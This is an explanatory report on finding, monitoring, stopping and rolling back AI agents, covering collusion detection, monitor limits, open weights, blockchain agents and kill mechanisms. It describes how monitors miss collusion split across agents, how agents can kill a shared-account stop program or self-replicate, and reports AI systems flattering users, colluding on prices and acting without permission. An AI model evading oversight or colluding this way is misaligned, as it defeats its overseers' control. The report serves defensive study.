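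One reason for their caution is privacy. Even if an identifier contains no name, a record of when and where an agent was active may reveal whose it is. Businesses could track the agent across sites, as they track people with cookies, and governments could demand the list that connects identifiers to accounts. Attackers might use a leaked list to choose valuable targets. Chan and colleagues add that losing anonymity can deter whistleblowers. They suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the identity and reveal it only when necessary, much as an internet provider does in a criminal investigation. Even an employer's own inventory raises privacy concerns, because hourly scans of a laptop show when its user is working with an agent.

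Identifier requirements are hardest on people who run agents themselves, because they have no company to issue identifiers for them. The 2024 proposal cites Let's Encrypt, a service that automatically issues security certificates for websites, as a model for making registration easy. Without something similar, a mandate could push these users towards large providers or shut them out of services.

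Agents that never register are harder to find. A service can slow down or refuse visitors without an identifier, but it first has to distinguish agents from people and ordinary software. CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to do this, are unreliable, and an agent can write an ordinary program to contact the service in its place. People who use agents for fraud have a strong reason to avoid detection, so a registration mandate will probably miss many of the agents that investigators most want to find.

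Registration would help more with accidents, where the owner has nothing to hide. The wholesaler would probably have registered its orchestrator and sub-agents if the law required it. But the restart job isn't an agent, so the wholesaler would have had no reason to register it, and the job would have restarted the registered agents after they were all shut down.

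## Recognising harm that many agents cause together

A controller who has found every agent still has to recognise when they are doing harm. Coordinated harm, which several agents cause through their combined actions, is harder to recognise because each agent may look harmless on its own. A monitor can sometimes stop it in time if somebody has specified the harmful event in advance and the monitor can hold back the action that would complete it. There is much less evidence that monitors can recognise coordinated harm that nobody has specified.

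### What no detector can decide

Some limits on monitors are mathematical. Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, defined a virus as a program that can infect other programs by inserting a copy of itself. He proved that no detector can distinguish viruses from other programs without error. The argument in *Cure of Computer Viruses* supposes that a perfect detector exists. Somebody could then write a program that runs the detector on itself, infects other programs if the verdict is "not a virus", and does nothing if the verdict is "virus", so the detector would be wrong either way.

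Henry Rice had proved a more general result in 1953. Rice's theorem concerns what programs do, such as whether they ever print the number 7. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no procedure can decide correctly for every program whether it has it.

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies this kind of reasoning to harm. It starts from Alan Turing's proof that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will finish or run forever. If a harmful action is added to the end of any harmless program, the combined program does harm only if the original part finishes. A perfect test for harm would therefore also reveal which programs finish. Turing proved that impossible, so no such test can exist.

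Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that nobody can guarantee that a superintelligence will be contained. CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, replies in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that the argument does not rule out practical work on safety. Evans (2017) takes a similar view of viruses in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, and recommends redefining the problem and looking for solutions that work well in practice.

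One way to redefine the problem is to restrict a program instead of trying to predict what it will do. In the proof, the combined program can do harm only through its last action. A gate that blocks this action prevents the harm, and nobody has to know whether the program would ever have reached it. Limits on running time work similarly. Alfonseca and colleagues mention a machine with only five internal states that runs for 47,176,870 steps before it stops. Its behaviour is very hard to predict from its design, but a monitor with a limit of a million steps would stop it at that point.

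The theorem also covers only controls that block every harmful action and allow every harmless one. It doesn't rule out a gate that blocks every harmful action and some harmless ones, which many controllers would accept.

Alfonseca and colleagues agree that engineers can verify restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. They argue that this won't help with a superintelligence, which must be able to run any program and take in the state of the world. A company can, however, restrict an agent's actions without restricting how its model computes them. Lu's example is a network policy that blocks the public internet. Deciding where to put the boundary is harder, because the wholesaler's agents send correct and incorrect invoices with the same mail command, whereas in the proof harming humans is a single command.

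### What a monitor can enforce while agents run

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, examined monitors that watch a system run and halt it when it is about to break a policy. He proved that they can enforce only safety properties, which are policies where every violation happens at a definite point in the run and nothing later can undo it.

In one of his examples, a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor has two states, "nothing read" and "file read", and switches to the second when the program reads a file. If the program then tries to send a message, the monitor halts it.

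A monitor of this kind can't enforce a policy that every paying customer eventually receives the service, because at any moment the service might still arrive. It also can't precisely enforce a policy that no information leaks. Whether an e-mail leaks a secret depends on whether the agent would have written something different had the secret been different, and a record of one run can't show that. The monitor can enforce a cruder rule, such as a ban on all messages after the agent reads the secret, but this also blocks harmless messages.

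Schneider's monitor has to see every relevant step, be able to halt the system, and be protected from tampering by the system. Seeing every step is hard because a system may have many ways to send a message, some of them obscure, and a rule about sending has to cover them all.

A monitor can watch one program or a whole network, and this choice affects whether it can detect harm that several agents cause together. Suppose the wholesaler forbids its agents to send messages outside the company after reading the customer ledger. One sub-agent reads the ledger and saves a summary, and another e-mails the summary to an outsider. If each sub-agent has its own monitor, neither monitor detects a violation, because the first sub-agent never sends anything and the second never opens the ledger.

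A monitor that covers both agents could catch this. But if it halted every agent that sent a message after any agent had read the ledger, it would stop the company's mail whenever an agent read the ledger for routine work. A usable rule has to track the data from the ledger to the summary and then to the e-mail.

### Two agents and two coins

Someone who examines each agent's record separately may learn little about the harm the agents cause together. In an extreme case, agents A and B each output the result of a fair coin flip, and harm occurs only when the results match.

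| Agent A | Agent B | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | Yes |
| Heads | Tails | No |
| Tails | Heads | No |
| Tails | Tails | Yes |

Agent A produces heads in half of the harmful runs and half of the harmless ones, and so does agent B. A monitor that sees only one agent can therefore do no better than estimate a 50% chance of harm every time, however much data it has. Averaging the estimates from two such monitors still gives 50%, but a monitor that sees both agents' coin flips is right every time.

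The problem can get worse with more agents. Suppose twelve agents flip coins, and harm occurs when the number of heads is even. A controller whose inventory omits one agent can then only guess whether harm has occurred, even with the other eleven records. Real harm rarely depends so precisely on every agent. If eleven sub-agents demanded ten times what customers owed, their records would be alarming even without the twelfth.

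Suppose two agents, A and B, each flip a coin, and harm occurs when the coins match. A monitor can block every match by holding back B's result until it has compared it with A's. Showing that the agents coordinated is much harder, because independent coins also match half the time. One match is no evidence of collusion unless the monitor knows how often the agents match in other runs, and gathering that evidence means letting some harmful matches happen. A controller who can specify the harmful event is therefore better off blocking it than trying to prove collusion.

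### What the monitor has to collect

In the coin example, the monitor needs both flips and some way to know that they belong to the same run. Other kinds of coordinated harm require different information:

| Coordinated harm | What one agent's record shows | What the monitor also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Customer data leaves the company | Reading a ledger, or e-mailing a summary | Which files passed between the agents |
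| Payments to one supplier exceed an approval limit | A payment below the limit | The supplier's total across all agents |
| A website collapses under too many requests | A modest number of requests | Requests per second from the whole group |
| Competing shops keep prices high | A series of plausible prices | Every shop's prices, and what they would be under competition |

The monitor also needs records of harmless runs for comparison. Agents that use the same model and similar instructions will often act alike, so similar behaviour alone is weak evidence of coordination. Agents may also coordinate without an agreement. Fish and colleagues found in 2024 that pricing agents built on language models settled on prices above the competitive level without being told to collude, as Rose and colleagues report in a study of collusion described below.

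Messages between agents are useful evidence, but collecting them may not be enough. In the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, agents communicated through channels that nobody had intended or monitored. Records of shared files, network connections and outside effects can help fill such gaps.

One company can collect all this for its own agents if it prepares in advance. Reid and colleagues distinguish this situation from one in which several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, and from one in which agents meet on the open internet with no central authority. In both of these, each organisation may hold only part of the record. Pooling the parts would help a monitor, but would also expose business information and personal data to the monitor's operator.

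The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Multi-Agent Oversight and Control* lists research that the foundation would like to fund, including methods to detect collusion from partial records of agents' actions and messages, ideally while preserving privacy. Reliable tools for this will evidently take some time to develop.

### Looking inside several models at once

In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) tested a way to detect collusion from agents' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text, rather than from what the agents write. A small classifier called a probe scored each agent's activations, and the researchers combined the scores to judge whether any group of agents was colluding.

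The probes were trained on simulated committee discussions, which covered 50 scenarios in 17 fields and included agents instructed to collude. They were then tested on different tasks without further training. These tasks included sabotaged code reviews, slanted news coverage, and blackjack games in which the players secretly shared information about the cards through publicly visible signals.

In blackjack, the best way of combining the scores reached an AUROC between 0.99 and 1.00 on each of four open-weight models. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen colluding run scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Language models that read only the transcripts couldn't separate colluding games from honest ones unless they had seen examples of the signals. Claude Sonnet caught 11 of 20 colluding runs when given a few examples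 from the probes' training data.

These figures probably overstate how well an operator would do, because no single way of combining the scores was best across all tasks, and an operator wouldn't know in advance which to choose. Rose and colleagues expected the best method to vary, since it likely depends on how many agents collude and how strong their signals are. The operator also needs access to the model's activations, which a company that rents a model over the internet usually doesn't have.

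AUROC measures only how well a method ranks runs, whereas an automatic stop needs a fixed threshold. In a later study by Das and colleagues, probes trained on the committee discussions still ranked runs well when colluding agents knew about the monitoring, but a threshold set beforehand could then miss far more of the collusion.

Collusion that developers haven't asked for may also look different inside the model. Rose and colleagues tested their probes in environments built by other researchers, where collusion emerged without instructions, and the probes transferred only partly. In one of these environments, the agents mentioned their coordination in only 2 of 229 colluding episodes, so a monitor that reads transcripts would have had little evidence of it. The study is good evidence that activations contain information that transcripts lack, but weaker evidence that a monitor could recognise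 new forms of collusion during real work.

A monitor with a 1% chance of a false alarm at each check has a 63% chance of raising at least one in 100 independent checks. Rose and colleagues describe a standard remedy from sequential statistics. The monitor multiplies together the evidence from successive checks and raises an alarm only when the product reaches 1/α, where α is the highest acceptable chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long the monitor runs.

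In the coin example, a match is twice as likely if the agents always match as it is by chance, so each match doubles the product. A mismatch reduces it to zero. If α is 1%, the product has to reach 100, which takes seven matches in a row (2⁷ = 128). A monitor that relied on this test would intervene only after seven harmful matches.

### One harmful run in 10,000

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when harm is rare. Suppose a company's agents complete 10,000 runs and one is harmful. The monitor detects 95% of harmful runs and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones. On average it raises 0.95 genuine alarms and 99.99 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are genuine.

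| Harmful runs in 10,000 | False-alarm rate | Alarms | Share genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 101 | 0.9% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 11 | 8.7% |
| 1 | 0.01% | 2 | 49% |
| 100 | 1% | 194 | 49% |

Reducing false alarms a hundredfold makes about half the alarms genuine. Using the same monitor only on riskier runs, 1% of which are harmful, has the same effect. This supports Lu's suggestion that evaluators review selected high-risk runs more closely and flag more uncertain events in them.

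If a person takes ten minutes to review each alarm, the first case requires almost 17 hours of work to find one harmful run. The company could instead stop every flagged run automatically, but it would then interrupt about 105 harmless runs for each harmful one. That makes sense only if the harm is at least 105 times as bad as an unnecessary stop, which may well be true of leaking the whole customer ledger, but probably not of sending one incorrect invoice.

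Collusion is hard to detect because so many groups of agents could be colluding. Twelve agents can form 4,083 different groups of two or more. A monitor that tested every group separately, with a 1% false-alarm rate per test, would raise about 41 false alarms on average if no agents were colluding. Testing all the agents together avoids this but may not show which ones to stop.

### Stopping the agents before the harm occurs

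An alarm can prevent harm only if it leaves enough time to act on it. The condition is

detection time + decision time + delivery time < time until the harm

where all the times count from the start of the harmful activity. Delivery ends when the command has taken effect on every agent that could still complete the harm. In the wholesaler's case, the employee was too late for the e-mails that customers had already received, but had 20 minutes to stop the letters.

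Suppose customer data will leave the company 60 seconds after an agent starts to collect it. If the monitor needs 20 seconds to recognise the leak and a stop command needs 5 seconds to take effect, 35 seconds remain for the decision. An automatic rule can easily decide in that time, but a person who has to open the alarm and read the logs probably can't, especially if they have false alarms to review first. Reid and colleagues warn that human oversight of agents can become saturated before people can intervene.

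If the harm requires another step from an agent, a monitor can hold that step to give a person more time to decide. Schneider showed that a monitor can enforce a deadline measured in a program's steps but not one measured in seconds, because it can stop the program but not the clock. Holding a step doesn't prevent harm that continues on its own, such as the letters that the scheduler will post at 18:00.

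### Predicting violations a few steps ahead

In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) tried to gain time by predicting violations. They focused on sequences in which each step looks acceptable alone, such as reading a confidential file, summarising it and e-mailing the summary outside the company. They ran Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated tasks and collected 357 runs of 2 to 25 steps.

Their monitor tracks the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, the most powerful tool it has used, and whether its actions are reversible. Twelve rules turn this information into one of five risk levels, from "safe" to "violated". Dhodapkar and Pishori used 285 of the runs to estimate how often agents move between levels. An agent at the "mild" level, for example, had a 13% chance of moving straight to "violated" at the next step. The monitor uses these figures, calculated separately for each type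 of task, to estimate the chance of a violation within the next few steps.

On the other 72 runs, the monitor flagged 94.7% of violations (36 of 38), on average 3.7 steps in advance. It also flagged 11.8% of harmless runs (4 of 34). A language model that judged each step separately caught 20 violations and wrongly flagged 13 harmless runs. When given the three most recent actions, it caught 22 violations and wrongly flagged 16 harmless runs.

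The type of task alone predicts violations almost as well as the monitor does. Across all 357 runs, agents committed violations in all 100 communication tasks and 80 of 100 data-handling tasks, but in only 6 of 157 technical tasks. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling run, without watching the agent, would have caught 180 of the 186 violations (97%) and wrongly flagged 20 of the 171 harmless runs (12%). The study therefore doesn't show that tracking the agent's steps improved detection.

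The measure of harm is also crude. The researchers labelled violations with much the same rules that the monitor uses. Neither the labels nor the monitor can detect whether an agent removed the confidential details before sending an e-mail, so some of the violations may have been harmless. The model also implies that every agent will commit a violation if it runs for long enough, largely because it allows data exposure and tool use to rise but never fall. Dhodapkar and Pishori caution that real agents usually finish their tasks and stop.

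More than half of the test runs contained violations, so most alarms were genuine. If only one run in 10,000 were harmful, the same error rates would produce about 1,180 false alarms per 10,000 runs, and fewer than one alarm in 1,000 would be genuine.

The study covers only single agents. The monitor distinguishes 60 detailed states for one agent, so it would need 3,600 for two and about 2 × 10²¹ for twelve, far too many to estimate from a few hundred runs. Treating the whole group as one agent would avoid this growth, but the monitor would then probably flag almost every group, because one agent will have read sensitive data and another will have used the network.

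A group also leaves less time to respond to a warning. If each agent takes one step every ten seconds, a warning of 3.7 steps gives 37 seconds with one agent, but only about three seconds with twelve agents whose steps are counted together. An automatic gate could still act in time, but a person would need the monitor to hold the agents while deciding what to do.

### AI systems as monitors

Written rules can't cover every kind of harm, so developers also use AI systems to monitor agents. The Axios article *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* describes a plan in which AI supervisors review an agent's reasoning for signs that it is going off track. Google DeepMind has analysed a million coding-agent tasks and used the findings to build a live monitor for its Gemini Spark agent. The company says most incidents so far came from agents misunderstanding instructions or pursuing a goal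 too aggressively.

Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley, objects that if a monitor doesn't report failures because it is protecting another AI system, "the entire oversight architecture breaks". A monitor can also fail because it makes the same mistakes as the agents. Suppose the wholesaler's sub-agents demand ten times too much because their model misreads a decimal point in the accounts. A monitor built on the same model may misread it too and approve every invoice.

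Lu recommends diverse supervisors, which may use different models, evidence or methods, and may include people. For the invoices, the best addition might be an ordinary program that compares each demand with the customer's balance. It can't detect a misleading e-mail, but it won't repeat the model's mistake. Probes and transcript readers could complement each other similarly, because they use different evidence.

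The value of a second monitor depends on how much its mistakes overlap with those of the first. Suppose each of two monitors misses 5% of harmful runs. If their misses are independent, both will miss only 0.25%. But if they share a blind spot that covers 4% of harmful runs, adding the second monitor reduces misses from 5% to 4% at best. Lu makes the same point about supervisors, who may agree because they have the same wrong information or have overlooked the same thing.

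The controller also has to decide how to combine alarms from different monitors. Suppose the company in the earlier example adds an independent monitor with the same error rates. If it stops a run when either monitor raises an alarm, false alarms rise from about 100 to 199. If it stops a run only when both do, there is about one false alarm and nearly half of all alarms are genuine, but detection falls from 95% to about 90%. Requiring both would filter out far fewer false alarms if the monitors made the same mistakes.

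Waiting for several assessments also adds to the decision time. Lu therefore wants designers to specify in advance when activity must stop without waiting for supervisors to agree, for example when a test could affect real people or systems outside the test environment.

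## What can still be changed once an agent is running

Acting on an alarm depends on being able to change the agent, and usually only some parts of it can be changed. The wholesaler can rewrite its agents' instructions in a minute, but it can't alter a model that belongs to another company.

### The parts of an agent, one by one

| Part | Who can change it | How fast | Does the change reach existing copies? |
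|---|---|---|---|
| Model on a provider's servers | The provider | Hours to a day | Yes, for everyone who uses the service |
| Published model | Whoever holds a copy | At once, for that copy | No |
| Agent program | Whoever administers the machine | Minutes, plus a restart | Only on machines they administer |
| Instructions and memory | The operator | Often by the next step | Not if other agents have already copied them |
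| Credentials | The service that accepts them | Usually minutes | Yes, for every copy that uses them |
| Scheduled jobs | Whoever administers the scheduler | Seconds | Only on that scheduler |
| Copies on other machines | Whoever controls each machine | As long as it takes to find them | Each copy needs its own change |
| Code on a blockchain | Usually nobody | Never | Does not apply |

The speeds are rough, but OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives actual timings for two of the parts. In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o made it flatter users and encourage impulsive behaviour. OpenAI decided on a Sunday that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions as a partial fix. On Monday it began a more thorough fix, restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours because a faster switch might have caused new faults.

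Editing an agent program's files usually has no effect on a copy that is already running, because the computer loaded the old code when the program started. The operator has to restart the program for the edit to take effect. Changes to the agent's memory can also come too late. Lu points out that if a second agent has read a saved instruction and started work on it, the controller may have to stop that work too.

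Unlike most changes to a running agent, revoking a credential affects even copies the controller has never found. It doesn't always take effect immediately, because some services accept a login token until it expires without checking whether anyone has revoked it.

Copies on other machines are a problem if the agent can make more of them. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes a design in which an agent earns money, rents new machines and treats each one as disposable. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), models have copied themselves on a single machine. In tests of the whole process, they could rent servers and write self-spreading programs but failed to complete it, partly because they struggled with identity checks. Those tests are older than today's strongest models, so they are weak evidence of what agents can do now.

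### Weights that nobody can recall

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, which are the numbers it learned in training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls such releases irreversible. In April 2024, for example, Microsoft researchers released a model called WizardLM 2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had forgotten a required safety test. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had already downloaded the model and put it back online.

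*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts OpenAI's reversal of the GPT-4o update with the case of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model downloaded more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face. OpenAI could make gpt-oss-120b much harder to get by no longer offering it, but nobody can reliably prevent people from using and sharing the copies they already have.

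It can still be possible to stop an agent built on open weights, because it needs a program, a machine and usually some credentials. A wholesaler that ran an open model on its own server could switch off the model as well as the agents, which it can't do with a provider's model. But the developer loses the power to stop everyone's agents at once, which Anthropic used when it withdrew two models in June 2026. The developer also can't monitor those agents, because there is no central point from which to observe how people use downloaded weights (*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, 2026).

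Developers could try to train a model to accept shutdown before releasing it. But users can fine-tune an open model (train it further), and Casper and colleagues report that people have done this to thousands of text models to disable their safeguards. Filtering training data seems to produce more durable safeguards when it removes whole scientific fields, but not when it targets simpler behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests. Accepting shutdown is probably more like refusing a request than like lacking knowledge of a scientific field, so users could presumably train it away.

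### Agents on a blockchain

A blockchain is a record that many computers keep in identical copies, with nobody in charge. A smart contract is a program stored on it that can hold money and pay it out by fixed rules. Marino and Juels (2025) explain in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* that once the network has accepted a contract, even its creator usually can't alter or delete it. Hu and Fangting (2026) recall in *Agent Inheritance Protocol* that stopping one rogue contract, The DAO, in 2016 required a contested change to the entire network.

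Their main documented example of agents on such a network is Spore.fun, an experiment launched in 2024. Its language-model agents have their own cryptocurrency wallets and social media accounts, issue tokens to pay for their computing, and create successor agents. They run on a blockchain secured by trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a processor that even the machine's owner can't look into. If an agent generates its keys inside one, nobody can extract them or sign payments in its place, not even the person who deployed it.

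These agents depend on money. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) describes them as agents that no human can reach in and stop, which may be true of a direct command. But under the experiment's rules, an agent "dies" if the total value of its tokens falls below a certain level, and whatever is left in its wallet goes to its parent (*A hybrid marketplace of ideas*, 2025). Hu and Fangting add that, in general, an agent that can't pay for its next transaction merely freezes, and anyone can revive it by sending it money, even decades later.

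Outsiders can make it harder for such an agent to earn or spend. Exchanges can refuse to convert its cryptocurrency, and the issuers of some stablecoins (tokens pegged to an ordinary currency) can freeze its funds. Marino and Juels warn that an agent could switch to services with weaker controls. Even when these measures work, they cut off the agent's money too slowly to stop it within a minute.

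Spore.fun's agents combine contracts that can't be altered with a language model that they pay to use. *Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain* (2024) describes an agent made entirely of contract code, which researchers put on an Ethereum test network in 2022. It could copy itself, and its creators wanted it to live for itself rather than serve as a tool.

### What the agent must not be able to change

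The controller needs to be able to change the agent, but the agent must not be able to change the stop mechanism. Lu wants to protect the records of what each agent has started, as well as the switch, because the shutdown program relies on them. An agent that could edit those records could delete a sub-agent from the list, and that sub-agent would survive an otherwise successful shutdown.

*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) recommends putting an agent's permissions and other rules into smart contracts, since a program with enough privileges could edit an ordinary configuration file. The rest of the agent could still change. The drawback is that nobody can correct the rules if they are wrong. Suppose a wholesaler's contract pays only the suppliers on a fixed list, and only the finance director's key can halt it. The wholesaler can't remove a supplier that turns out to be a fraud,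 and nobody can halt the payments if the director loses the key.

The wholesaler could write the contract so that a new key can replace the old one, but then whoever can replace the key also controls the stop. As a compromise, the contract could permanently require that a valid stop command halt all payments, but allow changes to the keys or the list if several people agree. Marino and Juels call for research on kill switches for contracts that agents deploy. The developer would have to include the switch from the start, because nobody could add it to an unalterable contract later.

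A trusted execution environment can seal an agent's keys. This protects the agent's money from thieves, but it also keeps out the person who deployed the agent, so the keys are the wrong part to make unalterable for anyone who wants to keep control. Most companies don't need to make any part unalterable. They can keep the stop mechanism on a machine the agents can't access, where an administrator can still correct mistakes.

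### Stopping halfway through a payment

Designers of industrial machines have long distinguished between kinds of stop. The standard IEC 60204-1 defines three categories, which Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* explains for robot arms. A payment best illustrates the closest equivalents for software agents. Suppose an employee stops one of the wholesaler's agents while it is refunding a customer £400, after it has debited the company's account but before it has credited the customer's.

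| Category | What happens to the machine | What happens to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It loses power immediately | Its process ends, and the £400 has left one account without reaching the other |
| 1 | It comes to a controlled stop, then loses power | It completes the refund or reverses the debit, then its process ends |
| 2 | It comes to a controlled stop and keeps its power | It pauses with its memory and access intact |

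A Category 0 stop, which cuts power immediately, is the fastest and needs the least cooperation from the agent. But a machine can keep moving after it loses power, and Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns people to stay clear while it coasts. Similarly, requests that an agent has already sent are still processed after it stops. Restarting the agent also takes care, because it may pay a £400 refund twice if the refund is still on its saved task list.

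A Category 1 stop leaves things tidier, but someone has to decide how the task should end. If the employee stopped the agent because the refund was going to a fraudster, completing it would be worse than leaving it half done. The program doing the cleanup may also be the faulty one. Operators therefore often give a program a few seconds to finish cleanly and then kill it, which limits how long a faulty program can delay the stop.

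Pausing an agent, the equivalent of a category 2 stop, preserves its memory for investigators and lets it continue from exactly where it was. However, the status of the customer's money stays unresolved, and the agent can act again as soon as anything resumes it. wenglor's *Stop Category* says category 2 is for changing a machine's operating mode, and operators may not use it when there is danger. The same rule seems sensible for agents, unless the controller also blocks their access to everything else.

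The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to halt "in a safe state", but Perez finds that laws of this kind rarely specify what counts as one. For the refund, the accounts are in a safe state before the debit and after the credit, but not between them. A single database can guarantee a safe state by making both changes or neither. Two banks don't share a database, so a payment between them needs another way to handle a stop between the debit and the credit.

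Designers can also reduce the effects that remain after an agent is stopped. *Cordon* (2026) presents a system that makes an agent's reversible changes in a separate copy of the data and holds its outgoing actions, such as e-mails, in an outbox until it has checked the task as a whole. If someone stops the agent before then, the e-mails are still unsent. In tests, the system reduced irreversible failures but added modest delays and some extra requests for approval. It wouldn't suit an agent that needs the reply to one e-mail before it can write the next.

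### Why rolling back is harder than stopping

Rolling back means returning a system to an earlier state, usually from a saved copy. An alternative is compensation, which means taking a new action that cancels the old one. Database researchers Garcia-Molina and Salem described this in 1987 as the saga pattern, and *POLAR* (2026) surveys agent systems that use it. After a failure, these systems run a compensating action for each completed step, in reverse order.

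The two approaches can give different results. Suppose the company's account held £10,000 before the refund and £9,600 after the debit, and another customer then paid in £250. Restoring the saved balance would return the account to £10,000 and erase the record of the £250. A compensating credit of £400 would bring the account to £10,250, which is correct.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026) found the same problem with files in *Can You Undo It?*. When someone else had edited a file after the agent, restoring the agent's saved copy erased that person's work every time. Merging the versions preserved the work if the edits were in separate paragraphs. If the agent and the person had changed the same line, the merge left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

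Waghmare and Sufi give three conditions for restoring a state exactly:

- Somebody recorded the earlier state in full.
- The person or program restoring it already has the authority to do so.
- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An agent's effects outside its own system often can't be undone. Restoring a customer ledger from a backup, for example, doesn't erase what a debt-collection firm has already read. Marino and Juels describe an agent that tried to tip someone $100 in cryptocurrency but sent $450,000 worth. The blockchain had no way to reverse the payment, so the agent's owner could only hope the recipient would return the money.

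Irreversible actions may be common. Waghmare and Sufi's draft list covers 536 tools that agents can use. Of the 203 that change anything, it rates 115 as irreversible. These ratings are judgements, and one of the researchers, working largely from AI suggestions, later agreed with only 75 of the 148 he rated. Where he disagreed, he mostly rated the tools as less reversible, so the draft may overstate how reversible they are.

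A rollback also needs an earlier state that is known to be safe. OpenAI had one in April 2025 because it had already run the previous version of GPT-4o in public. The wholesaler may not have one. If a note saved in March makes its agents multiply every invoice by ten, restoring last Friday's copy restores the note as well. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, calls rollback their rarest capability. Most of the systems it covers don't record which actions relied on which memories, so an operator who finds a bad note can't tell which actions to repair.

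A rollback can also leave the agent's context inconsistent with the world. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that an operator can always cut an agent's working context back to an earlier point, but can only partly reverse what the agent has done outside it. An agent restored to the moment before a payment has no memory of making it, and may pay again. Waghmare and Sufi mention a tool, ACRFence, that keeps a separate record of irreversible actions to prevent such repeats. Conversely, *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) warns that when an operator restores the files but not the agent's context, the agent may rely on facts that are no longer true, such as the existence of a file that the rollback removed.

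## Making the stop command prevail

Restoring an agent's earlier state can usually wait until the agent has stopped, but stopping it requires a command that works regardless of what the agent outputs. Whether a command does this depends mostly on which part of the system receives it. Methods that don't need the agent's cooperation usually stop other work too, and some are surprisingly slow.

### Seven levels of enforcement

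The speeds in this table are rough. They assume that the controller already has the access that each method requires.

| Method | What it requires | How quickly it acts | What survives | What else it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the model | An agent that reads the request and complies | At the next step, if at all | Everything, if the agent carries on | Nothing |
| End the program | Administrator's access to the machine | Usually under a second | Sub-agents, scheduled jobs, requests already sent | Anything else that process was doing |
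| Revoke credentials | Control of the accounts the agent uses | Seconds to an hour or more | The program, and work that needs no login | Every program that shares the credentials |
| Cut the network | Control of the machine's connections | Seconds | Work on the machine itself, and jobs elsewhere | Other programs that use the connection |
| Cut access to the model | Control of the account, or the provider's help | At the next call to the model | Scripts and jobs that need no model | Other agents on the account, or every user |
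| Cut compute | Control of the machines or the cloud account | Seconds to minutes | Saved files, and copies on other machines | Everything on those machines |
| Withhold a chip's licence | Chips built to need one | Days | Saved files, and work on ordinary chips | Everything on those chips |

The methods further down the table tend to depend less on the agent and more on other companies. No single method would have been enough for the wholesaler. For example, ending the orchestrator and its sub-agents would have left the scheduled jobs in place, and revoking the keys would have left the restart job.

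### Asking and forcing

Unix and Linux have long offered two ways to end a program. The first, SIGTERM, is a request to exit. A well-written program saves its work and exits, but a programmer can also make it ignore the signal. A program can't ignore the second, SIGKILL, because the operating system ends the process without running any more of its code.

Even the forced signal ends only one process and leaves that process's children running, and a process waiting for a faulty disk may not end until the wait is over. A Linux program can normally send either signal to any other program under the same user account, so an agent that shares an account with the stop program can kill the stop program.

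A message asking the agent to stop is weaker than the polite signal, because it has to pass through the model first. An agent designed to defer would be more likely to agree, but it may still be unable to stop. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with this problem. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make several agents fail. The agents had e-mail accounts, a chat server and the ability to run commands. One agent, Ash, had published researchers' names without asking, and an angry researcher kept demanding larger concessions. Ash announced "I'm done responding" more than a dozen times, but it replied whenever somebody new wrote to it. It had no way to filter its messages or halt its own processing.

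The software that ran these agents was also designed to wake them every 30 minutes to check a to-do list. Even an agent that fell silent when asked would start again within half an hour unless someone switched off the timer.

### A revoked token that works for another 35 minutes

Where a service accepts access tokens until they expire, revoking a program's access only stops the token's issuer from giving it another one.

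Suppose the wholesaler's tokens last 60 minutes, and the job that posts the reminder letters has saved one issued at 17:15. At 17:40 the employee revokes the job's access and the control panel confirms it. The token stays valid until 18:15, so the letters still go out at 18:00.

The wait gets longer with more agents. If each of the twelve sub-agents has a 60-minute token of random age, the average token has 30 minutes left. But the stop is complete only when the last token expires, which takes about 55 minutes on average (60 × 12/13).

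Five-minute tokens would reduce the wait to five minutes at most, but the agents would have to renew them twelve times an hour and would all stop if the issuer failed. The service could instead check every request with the issuer, which makes revocation almost immediate but slows each request a little. An operator can measure the real delay by revoking a test token and timing how long the service keeps accepting it.

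### Cutting the network, the model or the machines

Cutting a machine's network connection stops the agent from using valid tokens from that machine, sending anything out, or reaching its model if the model runs elsewhere. A script that it has already started can still delete local files, and e-mails waiting in a local outbox will be sent as soon as somebody restores the connection. If the stop commands and the monitor's records travel over the same network, cutting it also leaves nobody able to see or control what is happening on the machine.

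Cutting access to the model prevents new decisions but doesn't stop the work that follows from earlier ones. The wholesaler could block its own account with the provider, but the agent would keep making decisions if its program is set up to switch to a second provider when the first one fails. The provider can also withdraw the model from everyone, as Anthropic did in June 2026. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply with the government's order, according to an Axios article that Perez cites. Access came back in stages, and the public model did not return worldwide until 1 July, 19 days after the order. Withdrawing a model is fast, but every customer may lose access for weeks, even though most had no part in the problem.

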